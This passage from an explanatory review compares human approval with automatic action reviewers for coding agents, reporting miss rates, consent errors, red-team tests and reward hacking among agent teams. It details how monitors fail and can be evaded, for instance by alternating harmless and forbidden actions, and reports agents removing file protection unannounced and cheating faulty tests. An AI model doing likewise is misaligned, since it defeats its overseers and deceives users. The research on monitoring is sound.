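Both reviewers are intervening monitors. If the reviewer approves an action, it runs and the user sees no request. If the reviewer refuses, the action doesn't run. The agent is told why and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. In OpenAI's example, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. With the automatic reviewer, there were seven refusals, after which the agent found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a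 row or twenty in a session.

The user thus goes from answering every request to answering a handful, most of which come after a reviewer has already objected.

### One dangerous command among the requests

Anthropic tested people and auto mode on the same commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, to work in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

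The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused 6 that auto mode would have allowed. The remaining cells follow from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

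If each command had needed approval from both the person and the automatic reviewer, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone would have stopped, and it requires someone to answer every request.

People refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused 6. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, much as a medical chatbot and its monitor can miss the same errors.

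Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could reflect which testers reached the later requests, since those who click quickly see more of them. Either way, 13.6% is probably too high an estimate for someone who answers requests all day.

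In other respects, the 0.6 points may understate what an attentive developer would add when working on their own project. The testers had no project of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the command, and also knows things that neither the testers nor the reviewer could know, such as which server customers depend on.

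The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier for both people and the automatic reviewer to catch. Both would probably miss subtler commands more often, and we can't tell from the study whether the gap between them would stay the same.

Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode each stopped in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured auto mode's false blocks separately and found few, but without the same figure for the testers, the study compares only miss rates, not how well each distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones.

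Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm, so that less depends on either kind of reviewer.

### When people know what to look for

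People catch many more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays of a developer's browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them, compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The commands and the people were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of expectation alone, but research on rare signals would predict a gap in this direction.

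The players' vigilance led them to block safe commands. They blocked 45% of requests to clear out a folder of old build files, which is a routine step. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

Players still had trouble with commands that were dangerous because of what a file contained. The most-missed threat was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever the project's settings file defines under that name. The agent's log, just above the request, showed that the command would send data to an outside server, and 65% of players approved it anyway. A better request would presumably have to describe the command's effect.

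*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) described effects in plain language. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

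A second group had help from a model that let eight safe actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven that overstepped, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the seven, slightly fewer than the people who had reviewed everything. In the formula for errors prevented, the detection rate was 100% and the heeding rate was 53.9%.

If the model had blocked the ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all seven oversteps and three actions the user had requested. Whether blocking is better depends on how bad the oversteps were. Calling the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the task, but about 85% of the people in these two groups allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea rather than because they weren't paying attention. Far fewer allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling.

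The requests also didn't indicate that a model had picked them out or why, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an explicit warning. It does suggest that showing people fewer requests won't by itself make them review more strictly. This matters beyond programming because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that overstepped, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Developers who write broad allow-rules seem to have the opposite preference, but both kinds of rule let most of the risky actions go ahead.

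### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

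The published percentages for serious harm, 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind. Suppose that 100,000 sessions in each mode led to 63 cases of serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because refused actions attract attention, the percentages would match the published ones even though the two modes were equally safe.

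Users also chose the mode themselves, and they may well choose manual approval for the riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if people reviewed the work well.

Other differences could favour manual approval. Auto-mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction at every severity level it tested, and the result fits the experiment with paid testers. But Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor a margin of error, and the 6.3% and 2.4% don't measure the risk of working in either mode.

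### Faults that pass the checks

An action reviewer looks for commands that could do damage. It doesn't check whether the agent's code is correct, so the user still has to. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers do this.

Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible fault, so it failed an automatic check and a comment explaining the problem appeared. In the other two, it had a silent fault, so it passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing the work in.

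Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults that had a usable result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible faults but give no comparable rate. Such a rate would mean little, because nobody could hand in a task until the check passed. The comparison is therefore between faults that the software pointed out and faults that participants had to suspect for themselves.

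In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the required one. But many of these checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases, understood it in 30 and fixed the fault in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways.

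Participants were usually unaware that they had missed a fault. In 79% of the cases where a silent fault survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They saw their results between the two rounds, and some said that learning of a failure had made them suspicious, though practice could also have helped. A visible fault may have had a similar effect for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because only six people had a correct task in between, and some tasks were much harder than others.

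The tasks were small and the stakes low, and one participant said they would have checked more in serious work. But a single function is far easier to inspect than the changes an agent can make across a large project in an hour. Neither manual approval of commands nor auto mode would have helped with these faults, because the code was safe to run.

### Longer runs and different supervision

People had begun to supervise agents less closely before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch remained about 45 seconds.

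Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, though people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

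Interrupting an agent serves a different purpose from approving its actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues' respondents likewise stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%), while only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A person watching an agent can redirect it when it spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but is unlikely to react in time to stop a command that deletes a folder in a second.

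This suggests a sensible division of work, in which the automatic reviewer stops dangerous commands and the user judges plans and direction, which users already challenge. Ideally, users would use the attention they save to read plans and test results, but there is little evidence that they do.

The companies have measured an increase in how much people delegate. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Much of that increase follows by definition, since the approval requests counted as interruptions. Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review), but teams that adopt auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

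Engineers interviewed by Vorwerck say the way they work has changed. Kai Zhou at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. He left one agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests waiting. At Garner Health, a manager said employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their experiences show what is possible but may not be typical.

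More delegation gives an agent more chances to attempt a dangerous command, which could offset some of the benefit. In the experiment, people let 910 dangerous commands through and auto mode let through 116. On those figures, an agent could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before as many got through, and a 25% rise in output is far smaller than that. A developer who actually caught nine in ten dangerous commands would gain no protection from auto mode, so any extra delegation would add risk. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and a substantial improvement for those who had turned approval requests off.

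The automatic reviewer doesn't reduce silent faults. If agents produce 25% more code of the same quality and people check it as well as before, 25% more faults will get through. People may also check less well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents write.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it with other precautions. Wu and colleagues compared how much freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with their use of ten safeguards, and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs. These developers also often approved more without close review. The survey can't show that delegation causes carelessness, since relaxed people may do both. It took place in August and September 2026, as auto mode was becoming the default, and does not separate developers who used auto mode from those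 who didn't.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, fear that supervising agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. They draw on Bainbridge's argument that operators of automated systems lose practice and awareness of what the system is doing. They want developers to add deliberate pauses that help people re-engage. The result with paid testers doesn't count against this proposal, because the testers were given the kind of request that Mitchell and colleagues also consider inadequate. But if the pauses came too often, people would soon click through them too.

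Some users already decide which tasks to check more closely. Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

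## What automatic reviewers miss or wrongly block, and how agents respond

Published miss rates for automatic reviewers range from under 1% to 93%, and much of that spread comes from the kind of action tested. A command that sends passwords to an unknown server looks dangerous no matter who asked for it. But a command that deletes a colleague's files may look just like one that deletes the user's own, so the reviewer has to know what the user allowed, and users often don't say.

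### A fast filter and a slower check

Claude Code's reviewer decides in up to two steps, according to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode. A fast filter reads the pending action and gives a one-word answer, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows run at once. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check adds little cost overall.

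Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued. It removes the agent's comments on those commands, because an agent can persuade the reviewer with an excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider may have planted instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

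Anthropic also tried changing what the reviewer could see. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the output of its commands. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The current version also reads the project's standing instructions, according to Anthropic's documentation page, *Permission modes*. When a command could discard uncommitted changes, the reviewer first gets a note on whether there are any.

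An action is *overeager* when the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real overeager actions, 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
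| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions the filter has flagged. It can release them but can't catch any that the filter let through, so adding it reduces false blocks and increases misses.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare overeager actions are. If 10 of 10,000 actions were overeager, the filter alone would stop about nine of them and wrongly block 849 sound actions. Adding the slower check would let about one more overeager action through but cut the wrongful blocks to 40. A user whose agent was wrongly blocked 849 times would probably go back to bypass mode.

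The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which the reviewer missed. That is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer in these tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

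### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a *force-push* (which overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer treated that as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

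Anthropic's rules for the reviewer define what should count as consent. Some actions, such as sending private data outside the organisation, are blocked whatever the user requests. Others are destructive, but the user can authorise them by describing them exactly. For example, a user who wants a force-push has to ask for one, as in "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough. An approval normally covers only one action.

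Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push anything until they have looked at it. The reviewer rereads the conversation at every check to find such limits. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops the message that contained a limit, the reviewer can no longer find it. A rule in the settings file still applies after the conversation is shortened.

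Consent is easier to judge when the request is specific enough to show that an action goes too far. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action.

### OpenAI's figures for Codex

Codex's reviewer has more information. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it sees the agent's visible messages and command output, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, but can't change anything in doing so.

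Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's *recall*, the share of bad actions it refuses (100% minus the miss rate). Recall was 90.3% on invented cases of overeagerness and 99.3% on invented cases in which planted instructions had misled the agent. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the set included destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say the reviewer mostly let those extra cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a collection of whole sessions, but the reviewer got credit for refusing any action in a session.

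OpenAI's miss rate for overeagerness, 9.7%, is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the companies used different cases, and only Anthropic's came from real work. OpenAI did use real requests to measure false blocks, and its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may include correct refusals, because users approve nearly everything, including requests they should refuse.

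### When the user hasn't stated the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up old files and branches (parallel versions of the code). Each request had a clear goal but unclear limits. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of those that were acceptable.

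*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (Alibaba's agent) on the same tasks. Each task has an answer key listing the objects the agent may change, and an action that targets anything else is out of scope.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
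|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers were poor at separating out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code's did slightly better, at 46% and 37%. The difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant for any reviewer, so they may have done no better than chance on these tasks. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions.

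Yang and colleagues then sent the same actions to a stronger model from each company. With the stronger model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77 when the usual model judged them again. Qwen Code's missed 26 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower check, and Claude Code blocks an action when its reviewer gives no verdict. The refusals also blocked acceptable actions, raising false blocks from 23 to 134 in another set of 224 actions, all of them authorised.

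A stronger model couldn't help much because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's commands had returned.

### Whose files may the agent delete?

In one task, for example, a user asks the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts (saved files from old experiments) for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent finds an artifact in the right range that belongs to someone else and proposes to delete it. The reviewer approves the command because it matches the request.

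The reviewer needs to know both who owns the artifact and whose files the user wanted to clean up. A colleague's ownership is a reason to refuse only if the user wanted to limit the clean-up to their own files, and some clean-ups cover a whole team.

Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request in one statement. For artifact clean-up, it allowed deleting only artifacts that were in the development environment, owned by a user called alex, and part of a component called auth. With the ownership limit stated, the reviewer blocked the deletion it had approved before.

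To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the facts, they had nine models judge the same recorded actions under a common procedure. These are the shares of out-of-scope actions that the models missed:

| What the reviewer could read | Original request | Request with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus the output of earlier commands | 62% | 2% |
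| The same, plus current facts about each target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

Without the rule, more facts made no real difference to the misses. With it, they removed most of the misses that were left.

Reviewers most need facts about a command's target when the command identifies it only by a number. A job's number doesn't show whose job it is, so even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't read earlier output, compared with 4% when they could. Anthropic hides command output from Claude Code's reviewer to protect the reviewer from planted instructions, and knowingly accepts this drawback.

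The statements also helped the three products' own reviewers. Their miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false-block rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Since both rates fell, the reviewers were better at telling in-scope actions from out-of-scope ones, not just stricter. The starting rates differ from those in the earlier table because the reviewers don't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests, and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

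Some misses remained even though the reviewer had identified the actions as unauthorised, so more information wouldn't have prevented them. Codex's reviewer rates separately how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always with a comment that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

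### Why the same kind of reviewer caught 89% elsewhere

Auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the study of paid testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous as written. The miss rates here come from the 128 tasks, where most of the out-of-scope actions were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong object. The object was wrong because of a limit nobody had stated, so a person reading the same request couldn't have known about it either.

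Even so, a careful colleague might have asked whose artifacts the user meant, and Anthropic intends its reviewer to be similarly cautious. Its examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that is told to "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name. But a reviewer that stopped every unclear case would also stop a lot of authorised work, and Claude Code's reviewer already blocked 37% of authorised work in these tasks.

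The benchmark leaves limits unstated on purpose, so the 54–93% shouldn't be read as a miss rate for everyday work. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task. How often reviewers miss out-of-scope actions in practice depends on how often real users leave out a limit that matters. The three agents proposed something out of scope in 0–3% of tasks when the request named the exact target, but in 31–75% when it gave only a range of tickets and didn't contain the word "my".

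Someone also has to write the limits down. Yang and colleagues tested only complete and correct limits, taken from the answer key. Ordinary users may write less complete or accurate ones. In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who had to approve each action.

Claude Code can draft a description of the user's environment, including the servers and services to trust, from the project's files and the commands Claude ran in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole. This saves effort, but it gives people one more thing to approve without reading. The draft may also list servers and services as trusted when they shouldn't be, because the agent has already used them.

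### When the command doesn't show the harm

Even when consent is clear, automatic reviewers have the same trouble as people with commands that are dangerous because of the file they run. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

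With auto mode on, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, compared with 72% when nothing checked the agent. Auto mode also blocked 4% of the harmless versions of these tasks. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, which isn't how most people use auto mode. But any reviewer that reads only the request and the command faces the same difficulty, because both are identical in the dangerous and harmless versions.

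When researchers let their own reviewer read the full conversation instead of only the command, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 44% to 18%. False blocks on the matching harmless tasks rose from 52% to 62%. The extra text seems to have made the reviewer quicker to block without helping it distinguish the dangerous tool from the harmless one.

Caper first runs the agent's command in a sealed workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state. Harm fell to 8% of tasks and false blocks to 1%. When a model only predicted the effects from the code, harm was at least as low, but the reviewer still blocked 62% of the matched harmless cases. Observing the effects therefore mainly reduced false blocks.

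The typical review took about three seconds. Caper can't undo anything that has left the workspace, such as a message to another server, so it has to run commands without network access. A tool could also behave differently the next time it runs.

### Deliberate attacks

The tests so far mostly concern agents that overstep or make mistakes while trying to help. To test auto mode against deliberate attacks, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety. After the first round of tests, Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about the user's environment, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

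Apollo kept some attacks back for a second test, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the ones it had been shown. In that test, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic points out that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The rate could be higher for determined attackers, since Apollo's project lasted only two weeks.

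Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Without any permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded, so nearly all of the resistance came from the agent itself. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded when it had full access to the computer and 6% in Auto-review mode, where both the sandbox and the reviewer protect the user. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

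### What an agent does after a refusal

After a refusal, an agent may try to reach the same result another way, so Claude Code and Codex both send instructions with the refusal. Claude Code tells the agent to respect the boundary and look for a safer way. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The Codex agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it has to stop and ask the user.

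In OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven refusals. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, but also reports more generally that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

A specific reason for a block can help the agent recover. In one of Wu, Chen and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a database migration, and the command for it also deleted three tables. Caper blocked the command and explained that the database had shrunk and had no backup. The agent then read the migration script, made a backup and ran only that script, leaving the tables intact. Claude Code now usually returns just the name of the rule the action broke, which gives the agent less information.

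Showing the agent what it has done works less well than Caper. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested a system that lists the changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and the damage remained in 33 of the other 36. Overall, 35% of tasks ended in harm, more than four times the rate with Caper.

Anthropic says a false block usually requires only a single retry. That is probably right for most coding work, where there are several ways to do the same thing, but some blocks leave the user stuck. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes three in which the software blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. In a related case, the user had agreed to an action, but the software rejected it because the consent came through another task's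 output and not directly from the user. Requiring direct consent is a sensible precaution against forged consent.

The number of refusals is also a poor measure of whether a reviewer is useful. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all of them safe, would still have about a 10% chance of including a refusal. Gusto would have to examine the refused actions to find out how many were dangerous.

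Agents don't always accept a refusal. In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent found that a file was protected against changes, removed the protection, made its edits and never told the user.

### Why repeated refusals stop the agent

An agent that keeps trying variations of a forbidden action may eventually find one that the reviewer lets through. If the reviewer missed 17% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting through within three attempts and an 84% chance within ten. Real attempts are similar to one another, so the chance would rise more slowly.

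This is one reason Claude Code has limits on refusals, and Codex has similar ones. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row. A single approved action resets that count, so an agent could avoid the limit by alternating between harmless and forbidden actions. Codex therefore also ends the turn after 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews.

The limits also help with false blocks, because repeated refusals often mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. Claude Code lists recent refusals so that the user can let the agent try again. Codex lets the user approve a single retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

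In an unattended run, Claude Code has no one to ask when it reaches the limit. According to Anthropic's engineering post, it then ends the run, but according to the current documentation, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on. Carrying on prevents a few false blocks from ending a long job, but it also removes the hard stop when no person is watching.

OpenAI looks for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer and warns that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Penalising models during training for faults that a monitor detects could make this problem worse, because the models can learn to hide the faults instead.

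### Telling the agent the limits in advance

The most effective measure in Yang and colleagues' tests was stating the limits in the request, before the reviewer had anything to judge. They gave the three agents all 128 tasks again with the limits stated, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with changes to things the agent shouldn't have touched.

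The agents also completed more tasks exactly as the answer key required. The share rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often tried to save notes to a memory file, which its reviewer blocked, and then left the task unfinished.

The statements reduced the error rate as well as improving detection, and both are terms in the formula for errors prevented. The reviewers then had no out-of-scope actions to stop, but they still blocked about 6% of authorised actions in Claude Code, 1% in Codex and almost none in Qwen Code. When the instructions are complete and the agent follows them, a reviewer can only hinder the work. It remains useful when the instructions are incomplete or the agent makes a mistake, which users can't predict.

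### Rejected work that other agents can read

A refusal may also have less effect when agents work in teams and can read what the reviewer rejected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents could report the faulty test or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code that returned the answer needed to pass. This cheating is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

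Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where the software marked each submission as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. After a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat (34%) went on to cheat themselves. The miss rate, the usual measure of a reviewer, does not capture this later cheating.

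This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so we can't tell how many of the 59 cheated because of what they had read. In another of Vaid's experiments, 6% of agents with an empty record cheated, compared with 44% of single agents who had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

The comparisons between labels are more reliable, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how the record described it. When it was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. One likely explanation is that agents no longer had permission to use the rejected cheat but could still see how it passed the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. Deleting rejected work from the record might therefore help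 more than labelling it, but Vaid didn't test that.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In a test with larger teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. The second warning reduced cheating further, whereas people often respond less to repeated alerts. A note in the record itself made almost no difference. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

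The experiments with the AI reviewer and most of those with warnings used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

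## Monitors in emotional and crisis conversations

Researchers have tested monitors for emotional conversations mainly on simulated users and invented dialogues, partly because it would be wrong to expose vulnerable people to a harmful chatbot just to see whether a monitor helps. Harm in these conversations is also hard to detect. It can build up over many messages that would each look fine alone, and it affects a person's state of mind, which logs don't record. A monitor for a coding agent can judge one command at a time, and the damage from a bad command is visible in deleted files or leaked passwords.

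### EmoGuard advises the chatbot

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmoGuard, a monitor for chatbots that play fictional characters. It reads the conversation after every three turns. Its Emotion Watcher looks for distress and frustration in the user's messages, its Thought Refiner looks for distorted or contradictory thinking, and its Dialog Guide suggests how the chatbot could respond constructively. A Manager combines their output into short instructions for the chatbot. The user sees only the chatbot's next reply.

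EmoGuard warns the assistant, which may follow its advice badly or not at all. Medical systems such as g-AMIE check each reply before the patient sees it, whereas EmoGuard gives advice only every third turn, so a cruel reply can reach the user before EmoGuard responds to it.

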